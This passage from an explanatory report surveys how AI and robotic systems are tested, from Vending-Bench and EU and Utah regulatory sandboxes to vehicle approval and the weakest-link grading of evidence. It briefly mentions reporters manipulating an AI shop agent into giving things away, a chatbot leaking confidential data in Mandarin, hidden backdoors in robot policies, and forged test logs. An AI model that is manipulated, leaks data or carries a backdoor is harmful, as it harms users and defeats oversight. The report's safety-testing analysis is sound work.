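Employees also gradually tired of pressing the agent for discounts, so part of the improvement may have come from easier customers. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run the shop in their newsroom, where they found new ways to get things for free. A long field trial needs newcomers like these because people who know a system well may stop testing its limits.

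Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version draws on lessons from real deployments and includes dishonest suppliers and delays. Each model runs a business for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs, which would take five years with one real fridge. The simulation can now test how a model handles a cheating supplier before any real money is at stake, but it can test other problems, such as an illegal onion contract, only if someone adds them.

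## Trials under a regulator's supervision

Some field trials would be illegal without special permission. For instance, software normally can't legally prescribe medicine, even if it did well in a silent trial. A regulatory sandbox can provide this permission. It is a legal arrangement that sets who may test what, on whom, for how long and under whose supervision. Testers still have to choose a technical environment, because the arrangement doesn't include a simulator, a fence or an emergency stop.

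### What a regulatory sandbox provides

Ciarravano and Seferi, in *Cybersecurity Of and Through Regulatory Sandboxes*, list the usual elements of a regulatory sandbox: a basis in law, a limited experiment with an agreed plan, some flexibility in the rules, and safeguards that stay in place throughout. Sandboxes differ in how much flexibility they allow. Colombia's financial sandbox can temporarily exempt a company from regulations, while the European Blockchain Sandbox offers legal advice but no exemptions.

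Governments also use "sandbox" for schemes that change no rules. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* distinguishes regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises the test, from operational ones, which provide data and equipment under controlled conditions. Hybrid sandboxes do both. A health sandbox in Massachusetts is mainly operational because it offers invented patient records and checks medical devices for security weaknesses. A company that has "completed a sandbox" may therefore have received legal advice, a technical test or both.

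### Two routes in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that wants to test such a system on real people before selling it can join a sandbox under Article 57 or run its own trial under Article 60.

| | Sandbox (Article 57) | Trial outside a sandbox (Article 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The company and the authority agree on it | The company submits it for approval |
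| Length | A limited period set in the plan | Up to six months, with a possible extension of six more |
| Authority's role | Guidance and supervision | Approval, inspections and handling of incident reports |
| Fines under the AI Act | None if the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith | The usual rules apply |
| Harm to other people | The company is liable | The company is liable |
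| Outcome | An exit report from the authority | A report from the company to the authority |

The plan for a real-world trial describes its aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. Under Article 60, a trial is approved by default if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. Participants normally have to give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. Qualified people must oversee the trial and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the company has to inform the authority and either reduce the danger immediately or stop the trial until it has done so. In a sandbox, the authority can itself suspend the test, permanently if nothing else works.

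These conditions suit software better than machines. A recruiter can reopen an application that the software rejected, but a collision can't be reversed. Consent is also harder to get from people on a street. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the trial, which fits a job applicant better than a pedestrian who happens to cross in front of a test car.

The European Union's Article 60a, added in 2026, lets member states allow trials of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. It keeps Article 60's conditions on consent and oversight but drops the requirement that decisions be reversible. This omission is realistic, but it means that protection has to come from low speeds, safety drivers and independent brakes instead. Each country that allows such trials must set up a framework with a mandatory testing plan and notify the European Commission before using it.

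### Deadlines and sandboxes in operation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline for member states to open a national sandbox by a year, to 2 August 2027. It also extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and allowed the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox for systems it supervises. The new provisions on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

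The requirements that these tests prepare companies for will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company with a stand-alone system will have only four months to use it before the requirements apply.

Few national sandboxes had opened by the latest available counts. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one in operation, which had started with 12 high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had already described Denmark's as operational that May, so the two sources may differ on what qualifies. Germany chose to run a simulation first. Its network regulator, whose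 page *AI regulatory sandboxes* explains the scheme, began the simulation in May 2025 and published a final report in March 2026.

Marcelin warns that authorities with unequal resources may supervise unequally, and that companies may pick the most lenient sandbox. On 4 December 2026, member states agreed on common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, not only those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the principles call for clear rules on liability, procedures to stop harmful experiments and guidance on evaluating results. The principles are only a recommendation, so a country can still keep a lenient sandbox.

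### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah relaxes its rules through contracts with individual companies, called regulatory mitigation agreements. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that an agreement can include fines, compensation for users and time to correct violations. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

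With one prescription per patient and an assumed weekly sample of 20, each stage could detect the following:

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers find no errors | Chance of including an error if 1% of prescriptions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | 100 | 3% | 63% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 0.75% | 98% |
| Weekly sample | 20 a week | 14% from one week | 18% a week |

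The upper limits are at 95% confidence and follow from the same reasoning as the estimates for accident-free driving. The first stage protects patients best, because the physician can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. But it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Two errors in 100 prescriptions would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. The second stage measures the rate more precisely, but by the time a physician notices a mistake, the patient may already be using the medicine. At an error rate of 1%, that would happen to about four of the 400 patients.

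The weekly sample detects faults slowly. Suppose an update makes 1% of prescriptions wrong, and the AI writes 200 a week. It would take 15 weeks of sampling to have a 95% chance of including even one faulty prescription, and by then about 30 patients would have received one. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner. Returning to reviewing every prescription for a while after each update would also help.

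All these figures assume that the physician recognises every error. If physicians catch only 80% of them, a true error rate of up to 3.7% is still plausible after a clean record over the first 100 patients. Some errors are invisible to any reviewer. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy and the physician sees only the same answers as the AI, both will approve the wrong cream.

Like other small trials, the pilot will probably miss very rare errors. The main protection against them is the sandbox's restriction on treatments. The AI can choose only from a few medicines that patients apply to the skin, which limits the damage from a wrong choice even if nobody notices the mistake.

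An older Utah pilot has already produced results. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has handled renewals of prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote. The stages are similar but the numbers are larger, with a physician reviewing renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Healthesystems. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that the AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician.

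These results are hard to interpret. A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error, and the study didn't measure how often two doctors would disagree about the same renewals. The reviewers knew what the AI had recommended, and they may have been lenient because they worked for Doctronic. The sample was also small. Even if the first stage had covered all 250 patients, with one case each, the 95% interval for agreement would run from 86% to 94%. Utah has started an independent review. Its design would be stronger if the reviewers judged a mixture of human and AI decisions without knowing which were which.

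### Approving automated cars

A sandbox permits a temporary trial but not sale. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. Countries that apply the same United Nations vehicle regulation accept each other's approvals under it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the safety agency intervenes afterwards, as it did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

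A short list of track tests can't represent everything an automated car will meet, so the UN guidelines *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving* combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose a lorry cuts in front of the car. In an audit, the authority examines how the manufacturer identified this danger, what the car is supposed to do, and who checks changes to the software. Simulation covers thousands of versions of the cut-in, with different gaps, speeds and road surfaces. A track test repeats a few of them with a real car and a dummy target. Road tests show how the car behaves in ordinary traffic, but testers can't stage a dangerous cut-in there. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer monitors it and reports safety problems, including situations missing from the original list of scenarios.

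The authority also has to decide whether to trust the simulator. In a credibility assessment, the manufacturer documents who maintains the simulator, where its data come from, how engineers verified the software, how closely its results match physical tests, and how uncertain those results are. If the real car needs 60 centimetres more to stop than the simulated one, a car that stops 50 centimetres short of the lorry in simulation would probably hit it in reality. The authority can reject that pass but still accept runs in which the car stops several metres short.

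Each method makes up for a weakness in another. An audit can reveal that nobody considered a lorry with an overhanging load, an oversight that simulating cut-ins with ordinary lorries would never expose. But an audit relies heavily on the manufacturer's own documents, so the authority needs physical tests to check whether the car behaves as they describe.

The UN forum for vehicle rules planned a global regulation on automated driving for 2026, with one text for countries that approve vehicles and another for countries where manufacturers certify their own. A European Union (2026) regulation from March added technical requirements for automated valet parking to the EU's own approval rules, and approval authorities or their technical services must assess whether a system meets them.

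### Supervised learning or a seal of approval

Supporters say regulatory sandboxes help find problems while a product still has few users. A pilot in Singapore brought together 17 organisations that use AI and 16 specialist testers. The OECD reports that one chatbot in the pilot handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when someone asked in Mandarin. This example supports hybrid sandboxes in particular, because a technical test found the leak and legal supervision alone would probably have missed it. Regulators also learn from sandboxes, and Spain's authority used its first one to write guidance for other companies.

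Critics worry that people in a trial lose protection. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the renewal pilot. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the letter in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

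How much protection a trial removes depends on the usual alternative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's AI should need access to patients' existing health records, and compares this with the information available in routine renewals. The comparison is fair because a doctor may also renew a prescription without the full record. However, a gap in the AI's information can affect everyone who uses it. The critics' case is therefore strongest for the later stages, when the AI handles more patients and physicians check a smaller share of its decisions.

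The other worry is that customers will mistake participation for approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology. In the EU the distinction is less clear, because Article 57 requires authorities to take a sandbox's exit report "positively into account" when they later assess the product. Singh and colleagues point out that a regulatory sandbox can't by itself establish that a system works or is safe to deploy. Giving weight to an exit report is reasonable if it contains good test results, but a report about legal advice shouldn't count as evidence that a robot arm stops in time. Outsiders often can't check which kind a report is, because it is published only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities do have to publish annual reports or summaries of them.

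Evidence on whether sandboxes achieve their aims comes mostly from finance. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies that completed testing in the British financial regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that authorisation took 40% less time. The investment figure can't show how much the sandbox helped, because the regulator selects the companies, and promising ones would have attracted more money anyway. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) used a stronger design. They compared companies' funding before and after entry with that of companies that had not entered, and found a 15% increase in the capital raised.

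Neither result measures whether customers were safer. A useful evaluation of Utah's acne pilot would compare wrong prescriptions, side effects and treatment delays among its patients with those among similar patients who saw a doctor. It would also continue after physicians stop checking every case.

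## Choosing and combining test environments

Testers usually need several environments, whether or not a regulator supervises their trials, because every environment leaves something out. Which ones they choose depends on what they want to claim about the system and on whether it senses, acts or communicates through a physical process.

### From a claim to a set of tests

Testers should start by writing down the deployment claim. "The warehouse robot is safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that the arm, moving at up to 0.5 metres per second with cartons of up to two kilograms, stops before it touches a hand resting on a shelf in its path.

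Next, the testers list the physical channels that the claim depends on. The camera has to show the hand, the computer has to respond in time, and the brakes have to stop the arm. The radio link's delay belongs on the list only if a remote server, rather than the robot's own computer, triggers the stop.

For each channel, the testers then look for the least dangerous environment that contains either the real channel or a model of it validated for this purpose. They can test the camera in shadow operation, time the computer on a hardware-in-the-loop bench with a simulated arm, and measure braking in a fenced laboratory with a dummy hand. None of these tests puts a person within reach of a moving arm. A field trial can then show what these tests can't, such as how often staff rest their hands on the shelves.

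| What the system does | Example | What the claim usually depends on | Least dangerous suitable tests | What often remains for a field trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only computes | An agent that handles returns | Permissions and the state of accounts | Isolated software environment with realistic tools | Reactions of customers and banks |
| Senses | Software that counts stock from camera images | Light, noise and calibration | Recorded data, then shadow operation | How staff use the counts |
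| Acts | A controller that runs irrigation pumps on a schedule | Flow, force and wear | Validated simulation, then real pumps on a bench | Wear over a whole season |
| Communicates | Software that divides a radio network's capacity | Delay, loss and interference | Network simulation, then a channel emulator | Local obstacles and new transmitters |
| Does all three | The warehouse robot | All of these physical channels and the feedback between them | Closed-loop simulation, hardware in the loop, then a fenced laboratory | How people behave around the robot |

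A system that does all three also needs a test in which every channel is real at once. Separate tests of the camera, computer and brakes would miss a failure that occurs only when a blurred image slows the computer while the arm carries its heaviest carton.

Sometimes no safe test environment can reproduce the real operating conditions. Babula, Bertch and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers could not fully test it on the ground because of gravity, its size and the extreme cold in which it would operate. They relied on simulations for many requirements, designed hardware tests to validate those simulations, and had a second team model the telescope independently.

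In its current simulation standard, NASA (2024) considers both the harm a wrong decision could cause and how much the decision relies on the simulation. A crude model of the robot's brakes matters less if testers already have plenty of measurements from the real arm.

### The weakest-link rule

Once the tests are complete, someone has to judge whether they support the claim. Singh and colleagues propose grading each necessary kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and letting the lowest grade cap the claim:

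cap(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D).

D is the deployment claim, Rel(D) is the set of necessary kinds of evidence, and e(d) is the grade of each kind d in that set. A kind of evidence is necessary if its failure alone would invalidate the argument for the claim.

Strong evidence consists of documented measurements that others can review. Moderate evidence is documented and plausible but lacks some validation or replication. Weak evidence is partial, indirect or unconnected to the conditions that matter most in use. If there is too little information to grade, the evidence counts as absent.

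Singh and colleagues list fifteen kinds of evidence, which they call dimensions, in three groups:

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Core properties of the test | Realism of the sensor data and surroundings; control over conditions; quality of observation; containment; reproducibility |
| Physical realism and integration | Portability of scenarios between tools; timing; network realism; realism of the motors and the plant; use of deployed software and hardware; match between simulated and real results; coverage of attacks and faults |
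| Scale, openness and accountability | Ability to run enough tests; access for outside reviewers; records of risks and approvals |

Few claims need all fifteen criteria. Singh and colleagues used them to grade eleven families of test environment, from driving simulators to regulatory sandboxes, against a typical deployment claim for each. No family earned a strong grade for the realism of its sensor data and surroundings, for its motors and plant (the physical system being controlled), or for how well simulated results matched real ones. The grades are the researchers' own judgments, based on published sources.

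### Four claims that go too far

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to four hypothetical test set-ups. The last involves a robot arm run by a vision-language-action (VLA) policy.

| Test result | Claim that goes too far | Lowest-graded necessary evidence | Cap | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driving system does well in CARLA | It is safe on city streets | Timing and match with real roads | Weak | It handled the simulated scenarios |
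| A detector finds attacks on the SWaT water plant | It will protect another plant | Relevance of the attacks and match with the other plant | Weak | It detected the recorded attacks on SWaT |
| An agent completes tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox | It can safely use real accounts | Containment on real accounts | Absent | It completed the tasks with the sandbox's tools |
| A VLA-controlled arm does well in Isaac Lab and SIMPLER | It is safe to work beside people | Contact forces, timing and coverage of attacks | Weak | It did well on ordinary tasks in these tests |

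The driving test controls traffic and weather closely, but nobody has timed the software on a car's computer or compared its simulated driving with real driving. Simulating more weather conditions would not fix either problem.

The SWaT water treatment testbed has real pumps and controllers, but a detector's results there are still weak evidence that it would work at another plant, because attackers may have different ways into that plant. Testers would need attacks that suit the other plant.

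The agent's claim has the lowest cap because nobody has tested its permission limits on a real account.

There is moderate evidence that the robot arm policy's ranking against other policies carries over from simulation to reality. This doesn't raise the cap, because a correctly ranked policy can still exert dangerous forces or contain a hidden backdoor.

### The warehouse robot, graded

The warehouse testers can use the same rule to decide what to do next. The grades below are invented and are for the claim about a hand resting on a shelf. That claim excludes deliberate attacks, so a security claim would need its own list.

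| Necessary evidence | What the testers have at the start | Start | With ten times more simulation | With a timing test instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera trials with real hands, but few in gloves | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Braking | Stopping distances of the real arm at full speed and load | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Timing | Response times from a workstation only | Weak | Weak | Strong |
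| Match with reality | 50 paired runs with a dummy hand at low speed | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Number of runs | 10,000 simulated shelf layouts | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Faults | Trials with a blocked lens and a loose cable | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Observation | Synchronised video, commands and brake signals | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| **Cap on the claim** | | **Weak** | **Weak** | **Moderate** |

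Suppose the camera software detects a hand when the arm is 20 centimetres away, and the arm needs 10 centimetres to brake. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm must start braking within 200 milliseconds to avoid the hand. The simulator uses a response time of 50 milliseconds, so the simulated arm always stops 7.5 centimetres short of the hand.

If the robot's real computer takes 250 milliseconds to respond when busy, the arm needs 22.5 centimetres to stop and hits the hand. The simulated arm would still pass all 100,000 runs, because every run uses the same wrong response time.

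For the timing test, the testers put the robot's camera, computer and brake relay on a bench and run all the usual software for a full shift. The slowest response is 140 milliseconds, so the arm would stop after 17 centimetres, 3 centimetres short of the hand. This raises the timing grade to strong and the cap to moderate. Four kinds of evidence now share the lowest grade, and all four must improve before the cap can rise again.

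The rule also helps identify which records need the most protection. Forging the timing log would raise the cap from weak to moderate without any test, whereas forging the simulation results would not raise it.

### Limits of the rule

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a grade is not a probability of safety. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, there is only a 59% chance that all five are true. If four were certain and the fifth had a 90% chance, the chance that all five are true would be 90%, but the lowest grade could be the same in both cases. Strong grades throughout also don't prove that the parts work together.

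The cap also depends on who decides which evidence is necessary. If the warehouse testers left timing off their list, the cap would rise to moderate. Singh and colleagues want the list to be based on an analysis of hazards and threats and any applicable standards, and they rule out dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient. This helps, but where no standard settles the question, a developer with a deadline can still choose a short list. Someone outside the project should therefore review the list before anyone sees the grades.

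A third problem is that the rule may undervalue independent safeguards. Suppose the policy fails to stop for one hand in 100, and a light barrier that cuts the motors' power fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in 100,000 cases. Grading the policy alone would ignore most of this protection.

### Safeguards as part of the claim

Singh and colleagues reply that a safeguard changes the claim. The testers now claim that the barrier stops the arm in time whatever the policy commands, rather than that the policy avoids hands. They need evidence that the barrier detects hands throughout the danger zone, responds fast enough and can stop the motors. They no longer need evidence about how well the policy detects hands, provided the barrier doesn't use the same camera.

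The same reasoning applies to software that monitors a policy and hands control to a simpler, safer controller. *SOTER* (2018) describes such a system for a drone, which flew about 1,505 kilometres in 104 hours of software-in-the-loop simulation. In 109 cases, the safe controller took control and avoided a potential failure. The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time.

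Grading only the safeguard's logic, which was correct, would have missed the fault in its timing. SOTER's developers think an operating system designed for real-time control would prevent these crashes, but a test of this would require the drone's own computer. Testers should also count false alarms, since staff may switch off a barrier that keeps stopping the arm for no reason.

This reply works well when one safeguard can support the claim by itself, but less well when the policy and the barrier protect people together. The failure of either one alone would not invalidate the claim, so neither fits the definition of necessary evidence. Singh and colleagues leave such interactions to the written argument for the claim.

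That argument has to show that the safeguards fail independently, because even a few shared faults greatly reduce the benefit of combining them. If one in ten of the barrier's failures comes from a power fault that also disables the camera, the two fail together about once in 9,000 times, instead of the once in 100,000 expected if their failures were independent.

### Separate scores and safety cases

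NASA's 2008 standard for simulations scored eight factors from 0 to 4, including how well a model matched real data and how qualified its users were. The overall score was the lowest of the eight, a rule NASA later dropped. Earlier drafts had used a weighted average, according to Babula and colleagues, but NASA's engineering board switched to the minimum during the final review. An average can hide a serious weakness. For example, seven scores of 4 and one of 0 have an equally weighted average of 3.5 but a minimum of 0.

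Taking the minimum also loses information, because a simulation with one score of 1 and seven of 4 gets the same result as one with eight scores of 1. NASA's 2024 standard advises against combining the scores and instead compares each with a threshold set by the project. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, had already distinguished the rigour a decision requires from the rigour a team has achieved. Comparing the two shows where more work is needed, but the standard doesn't prescribe the thresholds, so a project can set them low. NASA (2026) has also added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies the standard.

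Singh and colleagues keep the separate grades alongside the minimum, which they use only to limit what readers may conclude. This seems better for deployment decisions, because a manager who sees seven good scores may overlook the bad one.

A safety case handles safeguards better than either method. It is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to supporting claims and evidence, often in a diagram. For the warehouse robot, the top claim might be that the arm does not injure a resting hand. Either of two claims can support it, that the policy sees the hand and stops or that the barrier cuts the power, and each has its own tests. The wiring plan and a test in which someone cuts each power supply support a further claim, that no single fault disables both.

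In a safety case, a persuasive argument can hide poor evidence. Testers can reduce this risk by grading the evidence for each supporting claim. If the argument needs every claim, its overall grade can be no higher than the lowest of their grades. If either of two claims would be enough, the argument can take the higher grade, but only if the evidence that the claims are independent earns at least that grade.

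### Why later stages do not replace earlier ones

Field testing was still the main way to check robots when *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) surveyed 82 developers. A field trial exposes a robot to real conditions, but only those that happen to occur during the trial, so even a long field record is not conclusive.

A failure in non-AI software shows the problem. During the North American blackout of August 2003, an alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Operators spent an hour and a half trying to understand the situation while more power lines failed. About 50 million people lost power, according to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008). GE Energy (2004), which supplied the software, disputed reports that it had caused the blackout.

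The alarm software contained a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program use the same data at almost the same moment. The company told The Register (2004) that the system had run for more than three million hours without triggering it.

Three million hours without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the system. If 100 copies run all year, they accumulate 876,000 hours, so even this record is consistent with a failure somewhere as often as about every 14 months.

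Engineers found the error in a laboratory about eight weeks after the blackout. According to a news report reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, they slowed the system and inserted delays while feeding it alarms. A software-in-the-loop test can similarly delay each of a robot's messages in turn, making a rare coincidence of timing happen thousands of times in a night.

Earlier stages can't replace later ones, because a simulator relies on the response times someone enters for each device, and these may be wrong. If the data sheet for a safety relay gives 15 milliseconds but the worn relay in the robot takes 60, a simulated arm moving at 0.5 metres per second stops 2.25 centimetres before the real one would. A bench test with the real relay reveals the error in minutes.

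### Replaying a field failure

When a system fails in the field, testers can safely reproduce the failure in an earlier test environment. NASA's engineers did this in 1997, when the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft's computer kept restarting on Mars. *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* describes how they ran an exact replica on Earth for many hours, logging every task the computer started, paused or resumed, until the replica restarted too.

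The log showed a priority inversion, in which an urgent task waits for a resource that a less urgent task holds, while a third task keeps the less urgent one from running. A safety timer detected that the urgent task was overdue and reset the whole computer. Without the log, a replica would have reproduced the restart but not shown its cause.

Suppose the warehouse robot's arm touches a technician's glove during a field trial. The testers can look for the cause in stages:

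1. They feed the recorded camera images to the same version of the software. If it misses the glove again, the problem is perception.
2. If it recognises the glove, they repeat the run on the robot's own computer with all the usual programs running. A late stop command points to timing.
3. If the command is on time, they repeat the movement in the fenced laboratory with a dummy hand, the same carton and the same brakes. A long stopping distance points to the machine.
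4. After the repair, they add the incident to the tests at every stage and vary it, with other gloves, loads and delays, so that the repair doesn't fit only one recording.

If the failure doesn't recur at any stage, it still may not have been a fluke. The replay may lack the condition that caused it, such as a hot computer or brief radio interference.

Singh and colleagues list six kinds of record that let others trace a result. For the touched glove, they would include the following:

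| Record | What to keep | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Shelf layout, carton, lighting and order | Testers rebuild the wrong scene |
| Platform | Versions and settings of all software and hardware | A change in the computer's scheduling can look like a change in the policy |
| Execution | Images, commands, brake signals and interventions | Nobody can tell whether the robot stopped itself or a supervisor stopped it |
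| Ground truth | Video from a separate overhead camera | The software's own labels hide the hand it missed |
| Perturbations | Any delays or faults that testers introduced | A deliberate fault looks like a defect |
| Governance | The approved area, speed and purpose of the trial | Someone may use the result to justify a wider trial |

All time stamps must come from the same clock, or from clocks whose differences the testers know. If the brake log runs 100 milliseconds behind the camera log, a response that took 240 milliseconds appears to have taken 140. The testers would conclude that the robot had met its 200-millisecond limit and look for the fault in the brakes.
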